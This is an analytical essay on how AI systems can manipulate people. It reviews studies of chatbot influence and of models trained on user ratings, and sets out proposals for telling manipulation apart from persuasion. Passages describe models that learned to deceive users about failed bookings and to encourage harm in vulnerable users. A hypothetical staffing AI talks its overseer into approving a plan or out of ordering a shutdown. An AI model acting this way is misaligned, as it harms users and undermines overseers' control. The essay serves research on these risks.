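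Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, trace the problem to models that represent a person's values as a ranking of options. A ranking records what someone prefers but not why. When a society that accepted slavery comes to reject it, a ranking shows that its preferences have changed but not that the change was progress. They want models that can distinguish a person who reconsiders what is important, in a way she would endorse on further reflection, from one whose values drift through pressure or manipulation.

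This is the question of legitimate value change, which Carroll and colleagues associate with the work of Nora Ammann. Recording people's reasons for a change would help a reviewer judge it. If Alice says she worries less because her doctor told her the illness is mild, the reviewer can ask the doctor. If she can only say that the assistant made her feel better about it, the change has much less support. But a test of what she would endorse on reflection is unreliable if the assistant has distorted that reflection. Edelman and colleagues concede that their approach is mostly theoretical so far.

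### Limiting how much an AI may change someone

A developer could limit how much an AI changes people instead of deciding which changes are legitimate. Kanwal and Tran think an AI should try to improve what it estimates to be a person's well-being, within limits on how it may change the person, including how far it may shift their preferences or beliefs.

Suppose a developer measures support for nuclear power on a scale from 0 to 100, and lets Omar's chatbot move users by no more than 2 points a week compared with similar people who don't use it. Over a year this would allow a change of 104 points, more than the whole scale, so the developer also needs a limit on the total, perhaps 10 points. A limit on the total would also help with the companion chatbot that isolates its user in small steps, since each week's change may look harmless.

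A budget doesn't require anyone to choose between earlier and later selves, but it would stop a chatbot from correcting a badly mistaken view as well as from spreading one. An AI could also manipulate people while staying within the budget, and a shift of 2 points may be enough to swing a close election. A budget makes most sense as an alarm, and if a chatbot exceeds it, someone should find out how.

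Kanwal and Tran add further limits, based on the idea that people have preferences in several layers: short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to identity, and values. For one limit, called inner coherence, the developer measures disagreement between the layers at each step, adds it up over time and sets a maximum for the total.

A test that limits the total conflict between a person's cravings and deeper commitments could favor the wrong assistant. Suppose Alice's craving for burgers and her concern for her health conflict by 0.4 each day, on a scale from 0 to 1. An honest assistant that keeps reminding her of her health might leave the conflict in place for 30 days, for a total of 12. A soothing assistant that removes her concern after five days would have a total of only 2. If the limit is 5, the soothing assistant passes and the honest one fails. Kanwal and Tran intend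 the AI to bring people's everyday choices into line with their deeper commitments, but a simple total doesn't show whether the choices or the commitments changed.

Another limit, based on reflective endorsement, requires the AI to keep the person's dissatisfaction with what happened below some maximum, as judged from their preferences at the end. This helps with a user who regrets a wasted evening, but not with final Alice, who has no dissatisfaction to report. The limits on how much an AI may shift preferences would have to cover her case, and they apply equally to an assistant that changes Alice for the better.

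### Changes that nobody caused

People can give different answers to the same question even when no AI is trying to change them, so a difference between earlier and later answers may not mean that a person has moved from one view to another. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as how many children depended on them, how long they had waited and how many years of life they would gain.

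Participants made 60 choices in each of up to five sessions, over as much as two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients' details reordered so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. Keswani and colleagues analysed the 404 people who gave valid responses in at least three sessions. On average, people departed from their own usual answer to a repeated comparison between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was harder.

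If Alice gives her usual answer about a tactic 90% of the time, and each answer is independent of the others, two answers will differ with a probability of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. So if she approves of the tactic in March and rejects it in June, her view may not have changed. Reviewers could ask her several times both before and after the influence. If she approves nine times out of ten in both periods, her earlier and later selves don't disagree.

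Some participants did seem to change how they decided. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart the sessions were, the less closely the models matched. Some people came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to vary at random. Error rates in predicting answers were also 5–16% higher for unstable participants than for stable ones.

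The participants judged strangers, which is different from judging something an AI did to you. The analysis also left out those of the 1,410 participants who failed attention checks or completed fewer than three sessions, so it may understate how much people in general waver.

Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one, both or neither when the two conflict, and say it depends on why the person changed. If she thought more about the question, her later answer may deserve more authority. If she was tired, her later answer shouldn't count for more just because it came later. A reviewer can't distinguish these cases using choice data alone, so they also have to ask for her reasons.

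### Letting each self decide different things

Part of the difficulty comes from asking one self to settle every question, when different selves can judge different questions. For example, a reviewer wants to know whether the assistant treated Alice properly, while the assistant needs to know what to do when she orders a burger tonight.

Initial Alice has the stronger claim on the first question, because she gave the assistant its instructions and the assistant worked against them. Final Alice's contentment doesn't change what initial Alice had authorised, just as forgiving someone doesn't make what they did right.

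Final Alice has the stronger claim to decide about tonight, because she has to live her life. If outsiders could overrule her whenever an AI had influenced her, they could overrule almost anyone. They can tell her how the soothing worked and remind her of her earlier request. But if she still wants the burger after any delay she agreed to in advance, the assistant should usually let her order it.

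The same division helps with Derek. While he is ambitious, he can ask the assistant to push him towards poetry, and if he hates being a poet once he becomes one, he can tell it to stop. Original Bob's refusal is enough to show that the AI shouldn't have exposed him to conspiracy theories. Converted Bob may read what he likes, but this doesn't oblige the AI to keep supplying it.

This arrangement doesn't cover people who had no earlier view, such as children who grow up with an AI companion. It also lets a company benefit from its own wrongdoing. If the assistant respects final Alice's wishes, the company keeps a contented customer, even though the assistant made her that way against her earlier instructions. The company could at least leave her satisfaction out of the data it uses to train the next assistant.

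## Applying the tests to studies of AI systems

Researchers have measured how AI systems influence thousands of people, and their studies often also record what participants thought of the AI. A good rating usually shows only that someone was satisfied with the AI, not that they later endorsed its influence. A shopper might give an assistant full marks because it explained fitness trackers clearly, without knowing that its owner had set it up to sell her the most expensive one. She can't have endorsed this steering, because she has never considered it.

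To apply the tests to a published study, a reader needs to know what the participants agreed to, what they said afterwards, and what the results were on some measure that didn't rely on their opinion.

### What the participants agreed to

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 233 adults discussed imaginary decisions with the language model GPT-4o. About half dealt with purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and the rest with emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had four options, one designed to be the best and three designed to be harmful. One group had a neutral assistant. A second had a manipulative assistant, which earned 100 points for steering them to a particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the best one. A third group's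 assistant had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger evaluation, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers had them consider a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third read a set of cards that favoured one side. The others talked to the model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to oppose the policy. For half of these people, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics, and for the other half they told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

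Neither research team obtained prior consent to the influence. Sabour and colleagues presented their experiment as a study of personalised AI-assisted decision-making. Akbulut and colleagues told people in the investment study that they were testing a new platform, and told people in the policy study that local non-profit organisations, which didn't exist, were partners in the research. Participants agreed to take part in a study and talk to an AI, but they didn't know that it would try to influence them or in which direction. Omar would need to know at least that much about his chatbot. Ethics committees oversaw both experiments, but their approval is at most an estimate of hypothetical consent.

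*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025, mostly with the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study included no experiment, and these people had come to Claude for their own reasons. Those the researchers were most concerned about had often asked for the influence, with questions such as "what should I say" or "am I wrong".

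Asking for advice is a limited kind of prior consent. A woman who asks whether her boyfriend is manipulating her has agreed to hear an opinion, but not whichever opinion will please her most.

### Calling a manipulative assistant helpful

Sabour and colleagues asked people to rate the four options before and after each conversation. They counted a shift as harmful if someone moved from the best option to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another. At the end, participants answered open questions about the assistant, and the researchers recorded whether each person found it helpful and whether they mentioned signs of a hidden motive.

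| Decision | Assistant | Decisions with a harmful shift | People who found it helpful | People who mentioned a hidden motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Neutral | 28.3% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Purchase | Manipulative | 61.4% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Purchase | Manipulative, with tactics | 59.6% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| Emotional | Manipulative | 42.3% | 86.5% | 8.1% |
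| Emotional | Manipulative, with tactics | 41.5% | 75.6% | 9.8% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different shares for two of the purchase groups. These come from its detailed results.)

The manipulative assistants at least doubled the rate of harmful shifts, but most people found them helpful. Sabour and colleagues conclude that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation and saw these assistants as no less useful than the neutral one. This conclusion is a little too strong for purchases, where participants rated the assistant with tactics significantly lower than the neutral one. More than a quarter of the people who used it also mentioned a hidden motive without being asked.

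In the purchase groups, 63 of the 76 people with a manipulative assistant found it helpful, as did 39 of the 40 with a neutral one. Suppose a company gives half its users a manipulative assistant and the other half a neutral one. If a user calls her assistant helpful, the chance that it is manipulative falls only from 50% to 46%. If she says it isn't helpful, the chance rises to 87%, although this figure depends on a single dissatisfied person in the neutral group. For emotional problems, the same calculation gives 48% if she calls it helpful and 60% if she doesn't.

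So in this trial, praise was almost no help in judging whether someone had been manipulated, and complaints were somewhat more useful. The imagined assistant was different because its manipulated users approved of it more often than everyone else, which made a lack of approval evidence against manipulation. GPT-4o had one conversation about each decision, and an assistant with months to influence someone might come closer to the imagined case.

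Participants gave these opinions before they knew what the assistant was for. Afterwards, the researchers explained the study's aims, told them which options were best and said why the others could be harmful. The researchers report no further ratings after this explanation, when participants first knew enough to endorse the influence or object to it.

### Counting tactics and counting changed minds

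A harmful shift shows that an assistant influenced people, but not how. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure both *propensity*, how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and *efficacy*, how much it changes what people believe or do compared with the cards. They regard manipulation as wrong in itself because it undermines a person's reasoning, so in their view a guilt trip matters even if it fails.

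To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model check the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false promises. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of Gemini's responses when they had told Gemini to use them, and in 8.8% when they had given it only a goal. The second figure is perhaps more worrying than it looks, since each conversation had at least five exchanges. If tactics appeared independently in each of five responses, about 37% of these conversations would contain at least one, compared with 84% when Gemini was told to use them. Tactics probably cluster in certain conversations, so the true shares may be lower.

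Using more tactics did not reliably change more minds. On public policy, people who talked to Gemini changed their beliefs and agreed to sign a petition more often than people who read the cards, but Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference between Gemini with manipulative instructions and Gemini without them. On investments, both versions again did better than the cards at reversing people's views and getting them to stake part of a bonus. The manipulative instructions detectably changed only how often people became surer of a view they already held.

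The results for supplements were more mixed. Gemini with instructions to manipulate reversed people's preferences more often than the cards or Gemini without those instructions. Without the instructions, Gemini was less likely than the cards to strengthen an existing preference. The researchers suggest that the cards may have been unusually persuasive here because they appeared to be reviews from a focus group.

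People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them where it maligned other groups or raised doubts about people's surroundings. These are only correlations. For example, a model may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting persuasion.

Participants in India were more likely than others to commit money in the policy and supplement studies, even though fewer of them became surer of their views. A person can donate without having changed her mind, perhaps out of politeness or because she already agreed with the cause.

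Akbulut and colleagues call their measure *persuasive* efficacy because a changed mind may result from honest persuasion. A reviewer applying an endorsement test also needs to ask people who didn't change their minds whether they approve of how the AI tried to influence them, because someone who saw through a guilt trip and kept her view may have the clearest complaint about it.

The participants rated Gemini on qualities such as knowledge, objectivity, repetitiveness and helpfulness, and answered questions about their trust in AI generally. People who discussed supplements found it less knowledgeable, less helpful and more repetitive than people who discussed the other subjects, and it also had the least effect on them. People may like an AI that persuades them, or a dull AI may be both unpopular and unpersuasive. The researchers think Gemini's safety rules on health may have made it duller.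 Participants gave these ratings before the debriefing, so they could hardly have been judging a goal the researchers were still hiding from them.

### Thumbs-up and regret in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for disempowerment, which they define as the extent to which someone's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript seldom shows what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For example, a conversation has severe potential to distort someone's beliefs about reality if Claude confirms a delusion, and severe potential to distort their actions if the person hands decisions in many areas of life over to Claude.

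Claude models gave ratings of none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of the main model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since it treats "moderate" and "severe" as agreeing.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

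This sample contains no user ratings, so Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which people had pressed a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, whether the potential distortion concerned beliefs, value judgments or actions.

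The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In the main sample, they found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and for actions in 0.018% (about 270). Some people had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Most people who had adopted false beliefs, such as that intelligence agencies were watching them, kept believing them. Some had ended relationships or lost money as a result.

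Among the rated conversations, those in which people seemed to have acted against their own values got far fewer thumbs-up than average, while those in which they had adopted false beliefs got more. People may disapprove of a bad influence as soon as they recognise it, but this comparison is weak evidence for that, because the way the researchers identified the cases partly guarantees the result. They recognised distorted actions largely by expressions of regret, which come from unhappy users, and distorted beliefs by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which tend to come from happy ones. Someone who regretted an action but never told Claude would not be counted, which is why Sharma and colleagues accept that their figures are probably a lower bound.

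The regret is still the closest these studies come to a user's judgment of the influence itself, as when one user writes "you made me do stupid things." But we don't know how many others felt the same, and some of the regret may be about the outcome. If the ex-boyfriend had replied warmly, that user might have thanked Claude for the same message. "It wasn't me" is harder to explain by bad luck, because a message can succeed and still not sound like the person who sent it.

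### Why people might like a harmful influence

The high ratings of Claude's riskier conversations could have several innocent explanations. Sharma and colleagues considered whether people are more grateful for help with personal matters than with spreadsheets, but they found the same pattern in every subject area, so this probably isn't the main reason.

Many of these conversations probably did no harm. A grieving woman might ask Claude to write to her relatives about a funeral. That task involves her values, but if the letter says what she wanted to say, she is right to press thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, and they don't regard deference as bad in itself.

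People who dislike being told what to do may also leave early. Many of the most worrying conversations ran to dozens of exchanges, and the people who stay that long are probably those who enjoy it. The rating model may also contribute to the pattern, because its summaries treat replies such as "perfect" and "I'll send this" as signs that a user is accepting Claude's words without thinking. A satisfied user would then be more likely to get a high rating for potential distortion, even if the distortion had nothing to do with her satisfaction.

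The decisions in the trial by Sabour and colleagues were imaginary, so nobody had to use or pay for a bad fitness tracker. An assistant can also give useful information about four products while slanting the final choice, so "helpful" may fairly describe most of what it said. Participants were paid, with a bonus for the top 10% based partly on the quality of their conversations, and some may have thought it wise not to complain. The researchers also decided which options were harmful. One was a product with more features than the imaginary customer needed, at a price above her budget, though many people knowingly buy such products.

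The troubling explanation is that people like what misleads them. Sharma and colleagues have some evidence for this. When Claude risked distorting someone's picture of reality, it most often did so by agreeing flatteringly with what the person already believed, and rarely by inventing things outright. Users enjoy agreement as much when they are wrong as when they are right. In the worst cases, Claude told people that ordinary technical glitches proved a conspiracy against them, and none of the innocent explanations would account well for approval of those conversations. But the published ratings combine moderate and severe cases, so we can't tell how much of the extra approval came from the severe ones.

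Flattery can also harm someone who never gets to rate the AI's response. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which looked at real conflicts between people and found that flattering AI made users less willing to repair them. Suppose a man has insulted his sister and an AI assures him that she is too sensitive. He may well be pleased with the advice and still approve of it years later, but his sister doesn't get an apology. But some people are right not to make up with a relative who mistreats them. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know who was in the wrong, and the user's satisfaction is poor evidence of that.

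### What each study measured

| Study | Opinion recorded | Whether people knew about the influence | What the opinion measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues | Helpfulness, other ratings and open comments | Some suspected it | Satisfaction |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Qualities of the model, trust in AI | The researchers had not yet told them | Satisfaction and trust |
| Sharma and colleagues, rated conversations | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Unknown | Satisfaction |
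| Sharma and colleagues, 1.5 million conversations | Only what users volunteered | A few came to recognise it | Neither, apart from scattered regret |

None of these studies systematically measured whether people approved of the influence itself. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* came closer by questioning people again after revealing a chatbot's hidden aim, but it asked about the chatbot's advice, not whether they minded being steered.

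### Adding a proper test of endorsement

The easiest improvement would be to ask a few more questions after the debriefing. Akbulut and colleagues already debrief participants with a video, a written explanation and a required quiz. The quiz is valuable because people often don't take in what researchers disclose. Once a participant has shown that she understands, the researchers could give her the transcript of her conversation with the tactics marked. They could then ask whether she minds the hidden goal, whether she minds each tactic, whether she still wants the supplement, and whether she would use such an assistant again.

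For comparison, people who had the cards or a neutral assistant should answer matching questions about what they received. A useful comparison needs more than the 37 to 41 people per group that Sabour and colleagues had. If 90% of people with a neutral assistant approve of how it treated them, and 80% of people with a manipulative one do, a study needs about 200 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Akbulut and colleagues recruited more than enough people for this, but they also found large differences between India and the other two countries, so an approval rate from one country may not hold in another.

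Researchers should ask people again some months later and use the other checks for manufactured endorsement where they can. Someone outside the company should ask the questions, since Google DeepMind and Anthropic were both studying their own models.

Even a well-designed experiment of this kind is limited because participants have little to forgive. A man who learns that an AI talked him into a fictional investment fund may find it funny, but he might feel very differently if the fund were real and had lost a third of his savings. To learn whether people endorse influences that have changed their lives, researchers have to study people who have had that experience.

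Sharma and colleagues recommend interviewing users and following them across several conversations. At the rate they report, researchers would have to screen about 263,000 conversations to find 200 with severe potential to distort reality. If only one user in ten agreed to an interview, researchers would have to screen about 2.6 million to interview 200 users, and those who agreed might not be typical.

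Interviewers would also have to be careful about what they reveal. Telling Nadia that her tutor flattered her is unlikely to hurt her much. But a man who believes that his family and the police are conspiring against him, and who sees Claude as the only one who understood, might take the explanation as further proof of the conspiracy. A study that included him would need a clinician to decide whether and how to tell him. He may also be too unwell for his answer to count as reflective endorsement or as a considered objection.

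## Making human approval a goal or a rule for an AI

A developer can also train an AI to earn people's approval, or forbid it to act without approval. When a reviewer interviews Nadia about her tutor, the tutor usually hasn't chosen its tactics for their effect on the interview. An AI that needs approval will favour whatever tactics win it, so a person's approval is weaker evidence that the AI didn't manipulate them.

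Suppose 5% of the replies an assistant could give are misleading, and people approve of 90% of misleading replies but only 60% of honest ones. If the assistant picks its replies at random, about 7% of approved replies are misleading. Now suppose it drafts 50 replies each time and sends one with the highest chance of approval. At least one draft will be misleading 92% of the time, and the assistant will then send a misleading reply. About 95% of approved replies are now misleading, even though the people and their standards haven't changed.

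Training an AI on human approval often works because, when people approve of honest replies more often than misleading ones, the training removes nearly all the misleading ones. It fails when people approve of misleading replies more often.

### Changing the plan or changing the overseer

An overseer is a person whose job is to check, correct or switch off an AI system. Suppose Ruth oversees an AI that plans staffing for a hospital. Its developer rewards it for saving money and forbids it to carry out any plan without Ruth's approval. The largest saving would come from cutting the night nurses on each ward from six to four, which Ruth considers unsafe. The AI has three options.

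| What the AI does | Yearly saving if Ruth approves | Chance she approves | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes four nurses now | £500,000 | 10% | £50,000 |
| Changes the plan, keeping six nurses and cutting agency fees | £200,000 | 90% | £180,000 |
| Changes Ruth's mind over two months, then proposes four nurses | £500,000 | 80% | £400,000 |

An AI that maximises expected savings will try to influence Ruth, the overseer who approves its plans. This doesn't break the rule, because the AI still waits for her approval. The hospital's records show a proposal and a signature whether the AI changed its plan or influenced Ruth to accept it, so a rule that checks only for approval can't distinguish the two cases.

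The hospital can't forbid the AI to change Ruth's mind, because she may be wrong about the nurses. If the AI shows her good evidence that four nurses are enough, she will probably be glad to have seen it. But it could instead put the quietest nights at the top of every report and send the reports on days when she has just had bad news about the budget. The hospital needs to distinguish manipulation from persuasion to permit the evidence and forbid the rest, and it had hoped to avoid drawing that distinction by relying on her approval.

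The same problem affects Ruth's power to switch the AI off. Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if, roughly, it helps its users and leaves them in control. An AI that talks Ruth out of a shutdown she would otherwise have ordered could violate this condition as much as one that disables the off switch.

Making approval the goal instead of a rule doesn't help, because an AI rewarded for each plan Ruth approves might propose dozens of trivial plans or make her easier to please.

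### Fanatics and yes-men

The AI could turn Ruth into an engineered fanatic who cares above all about savings, or a yes-man who approves whatever the AI proposes. Stuart Armstrong's essay *Optimisation in manipulating humans* describes both types.

Armstrong derives the fanatic from a natural way of telling an AI to satisfy human preferences. For every goal a person might have, the AI scores points for achieving it only if the person agrees to it, and its reward is the sum of these scores. The AI therefore does best if the person agrees to whichever goal it can score highest on.

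Suppose the AI can achieve 60 points out of 100 on patient safety and 90 out of 100 on savings. It will prefer that Ruth care only about savings. If the developer doubles the scale for safety, the AI can achieve 120 points on safety, and will prefer that Ruth care only about safety. But if the AI couldn't influence Ruth, doubling the scale would make no difference, because it would pursue whatever goal she already had. Armstrong's check looks for such changes in the AI's preference, so it can catch an AI that turns people into fanatics.

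This check misses yes-men, because if Ruth agrees to anything, she is equally useful on both scales. The hospital could catch a yes-man by occasionally adding an obviously dangerous plan to the AI's proposals. A fanatic might well reject such a plan if it costs too much, so the hospital would need both checks. Even together, they could miss an AI that changed Ruth's judgment only on night staffing.

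*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a commercial version of this risk as "preference laundering". A system that learns what each user wants can gradually shift those wants towards its own objectives while appearing only to serve the user. If a shopping assistant gets its user to love expensive watches and then finds her one, it will record that it satisfied her request.

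### An experiment with thumbs-up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a developer trains a language model directly on its users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose safety training had made it behave acceptably almost always. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another model supplied the ratings those users would give. The researchers then trained it to give more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones. They used about 128,000 starting prompts in four kinds of setting.

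| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Supporting something harmful the user wanted to do | Encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking a ticket | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Claim it had succeeded, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice about trying something harmful | The user tries it and enjoys it | Leave out the drawbacks |
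| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model found it only by varying its replies at random. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour.

At first, every simulated user gave ratings that rewarded harm. In the therapy setting, the researchers then limited such ratings to users whose background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could still identify them when the descriptions didn't call them gullible.

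Targeting of this kind is hard to detect. A random sample of 100 of these conversations would include, on average, only about two with vulnerable users, and those users gave good ratings. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the model before training and the model after it had learned to target 2% of its users.

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training data, did little in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's test scores. Having another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users would probably find this harder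 to notice than a false claim that a ticket had been booked.

The main weakness of the experiment is that it involved no real users. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting was unrealistic, and they wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harm. They reply that the same problem would arise if only a small minority of real users rated this way. There is some evidence that such users exist, since people gave a higher-than-average share of thumbs-up ratings to Claude conversations with more potential to distort their beliefs or actions. Williams and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about whether the models' answers to factual and coding questions were correct.

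### Whether ratings cause flattery in ordinary models

It is less clear that training on approval explains sycophancy, the tendency of ordinary models to flatter users and agree with them. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises evidence on both sides. An analysis of Anthropic's preference data found that matching a user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. In another study, eleven models affirmed, in 48% of cases, whichever side of a moral conflict the user took, and preference datasets rewarded such behaviour. But researchers have also found sycophancy in models not yet trained on preferences, although this result did not replicate on OpenAI's untuned models.

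*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy through every saved stage of models whose whole training process is public. It concludes that sycophancy appears mainly in the earlier stages, when a model learns to predict text and then to imitate sample answers. It also points out that blaming preferences shifts attention from developers' decisions to users, even though developers tend to benefit when flattered users come back.

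This is compatible with the experiment by Williams and colleagues, which shows that training on exploitable ratings can produce manipulation but doesn't show that all flattery comes from ratings. This also means that a developer can't get rid of flattery just by ignoring thumbs-up ratings.

### Influencing people only as they want

One proposed fix is to consider what an AI is trying to do to a person, as well as whether the person approves. It was a response to an example in *The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018). An ageing billionaire is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews, and asks his valet for the family photo albums. He doesn't have time to look through them all, so the valet can sway him by choosing which photos go on top. Armstrong thinks the valet should pick a representative selection or, better still, ask what the billionaire wants to base his decision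 on.

But suppose the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, and the valet knows he also values flattery and would admit it after some gentle coaxing. It isn't obvious whether the valet should coax him. The valet has even more power if the billionaire wants to give his money to charity, has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, and asks the valet to teach him. The valet could emphasise low administrative costs, animals, or people close to home. Any of these would fit the billionaire's ideas, and each would shape what he values later. Armstrong doubts that a list of forbidden techniques can solve this, because an AI might bring the billionaire to the same decision through an hour of pleasant conversation.

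In the discussion that followed, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested that an AI should affect a user's values only in the way the user currently wants. Christiano would not want his AI to try to make him value something without his knowledge, even if the conversation were pleasant. This is a form of prior consent that covers methods of influence in general. Ruth, for example, might allow the AI to change her mind by showing her complete ward records, but not by choosing the moment when she is most worried about money.

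Christiano also proposed a check in which the user asks the AI what it is trying to achieve in the conversation. If it answers that it wants her to believe something, she can tell it to stop. If it lies, further questions will probably expose an inconsistency, unless it tells an elaborate set of lies, which would be a much more blatant failure.

Armstrong replied that truthful answers can easily mislead. An AI helping the billionaire could truthfully say that it wants to help him write his will. When Williams and colleagues had the models they trained write out their reasoning before replying, the models almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. If Ruth asked such a model about its aims, it might give her the same reassuring account each time, so she would find no inconsistency.

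Wei Dai raised an objection that applies even to an honest AI. Suppose it offers to explain the arguments for and against some moral view, and the user agrees. It answers all her questions truthfully, but it gives too much weight to certain kinds of argument, and its clear explanations make them very convincing. She may end up with a mistaken value even though she consented and nobody lied to her. Since the AI acts on what she wants now, it has no reason to lead her back to her earlier view.

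Christiano accepted this. His aim is for people to be no worse off than if they had reflected in the ordinary way, and ordinary reflection also goes wrong. He added that changes in work, schooling and family life over the last few centuries may have altered people's values more than AI will, without anyone endorsing it. Wei Dai still worried that small errors about how users want to change could add up, and that the AI's own tendencies would decide for the many users who have no clear wishes about how to change. Christiano agreed that these are open problems but considered them less urgent than making an AI that tries to help.

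The proposal is useful for someone like Ruth, who can say in advance how she wants the AI to argue with her. It gives much less guidance to an AI advising the billionaire about charities, because he has asked it to help him form the views it is supposed to follow.

### Penalising every change of values

The AI safety researcher Max Harms acknowledges that he can't formally distinguish manipulation from good counsel. As a stopgap, he suggests penalising an AI for both, by subtracting points for any difference between a person's values and what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Harms admits that this would discourage the AI from harmless conversations, such as one about the history of philosophy, that might change people in ways they would welcome.

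Steven Byrnes, whose 2026 review of such proposals also considered the idealised-copy baseline, thinks the drawback is greater than Harms suggests. Even plain facts can change what people want, he argues, as with the man who learns about octopuses. Harms replied that he means only terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. An AI could tell you that a shop is closed, which changes your plan to go there but not your reason for going. He added that he does worry about an AI warping his values by telling him a series of facts, so he thinks some of this caution is justified.

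The size of the penalty matters in Ruth's case. Suppose a two-month campaign would lower the importance she gives to safety by 12 points out of 100. If the developer subtracts £10,000 per point, the campaign still scores £280,000 (£400,000 − £120,000), compared with £180,000 for changing the plan. The penalty has to exceed about £18,000 per point before the AI leaves her values alone. A developer who doesn't know how much an AI could gain by changing someone can't be sure any particular penalty is large enough. An absolute ban avoids this problem, but the AI could then break it by telling Ruth a single fact that makes her value safety slightly more.

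Harms's distinction would also let the AI manipulate Ruth without changing her terminal values. She might care about patients as much as before and still approve the cut because a slanted report convinced her that four nurses are enough to keep them safe. A developer would need a separate rule against misleading her about the facts.

### An AI with no stake in the answer

Another approach is to build an AI that gives people relevant information without aiming for any particular effect on what they end up wanting. Ruth might still change her mind, but the AI would not have chosen its words to make her do so. For example, developers could split the staffing AI into two systems. One would draft the plans and be rewarded for savings, while the other would explain the plans to Ruth and receive the same reward whether or not she approved them.

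Byrnes sees a lot of merit in this idea, but he thinks it would rule out one of the most important uses of advanced AI, which is to discover surprising truths and explain them to people. A good teacher cares whether the student understands, notices where she is confused, and plans how to help. Beliefs and desires are entangled, so an AI that plans what someone will understand is partly planning what she will want. He would like an AI to resemble a disagreeable nerd who is determined to correct people's mistakes. One commenter replied that it is hard to distinguish this nerd explaining a truth from the same nerd explaining a conspiracy theory he sincerely believes.

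The developer could reward the explaining AI for how well Ruth understands, whatever she decides. For example, an independent nurse could write questions about what happens on a ward with four nurses, and the AI would earn its reward if Ruth answered them correctly. This seems workable for staffing, where most answers can be checked, but less so for moral questions, where people disagree about what counts as understanding.

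Better understanding doesn't guarantee a better decision, either. Suppose Ruth is choosing between two nursing agencies. She expects agency A to save £100,000 and agency B to save £200,000, but they would actually save £50,000 and £70,000. If the AI shows her only agency B's accounts, she learns that B would save £70,000 and switches to A. The accounts are true and her beliefs are now more accurate overall, but she has switched to the worse agency. So the test would have to ask about both agencies, and whoever writes it needs to know what the AI left out.

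A commenter on Byrnes's review points to one more attempt, in an Alignment Research Center report on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows. The report has an appendix on avoiding subtle manipulation. The commenter recalls that at least one researcher who thought about the question further came to believe it was harder than it had seemed.

### Recognising a manipulative message

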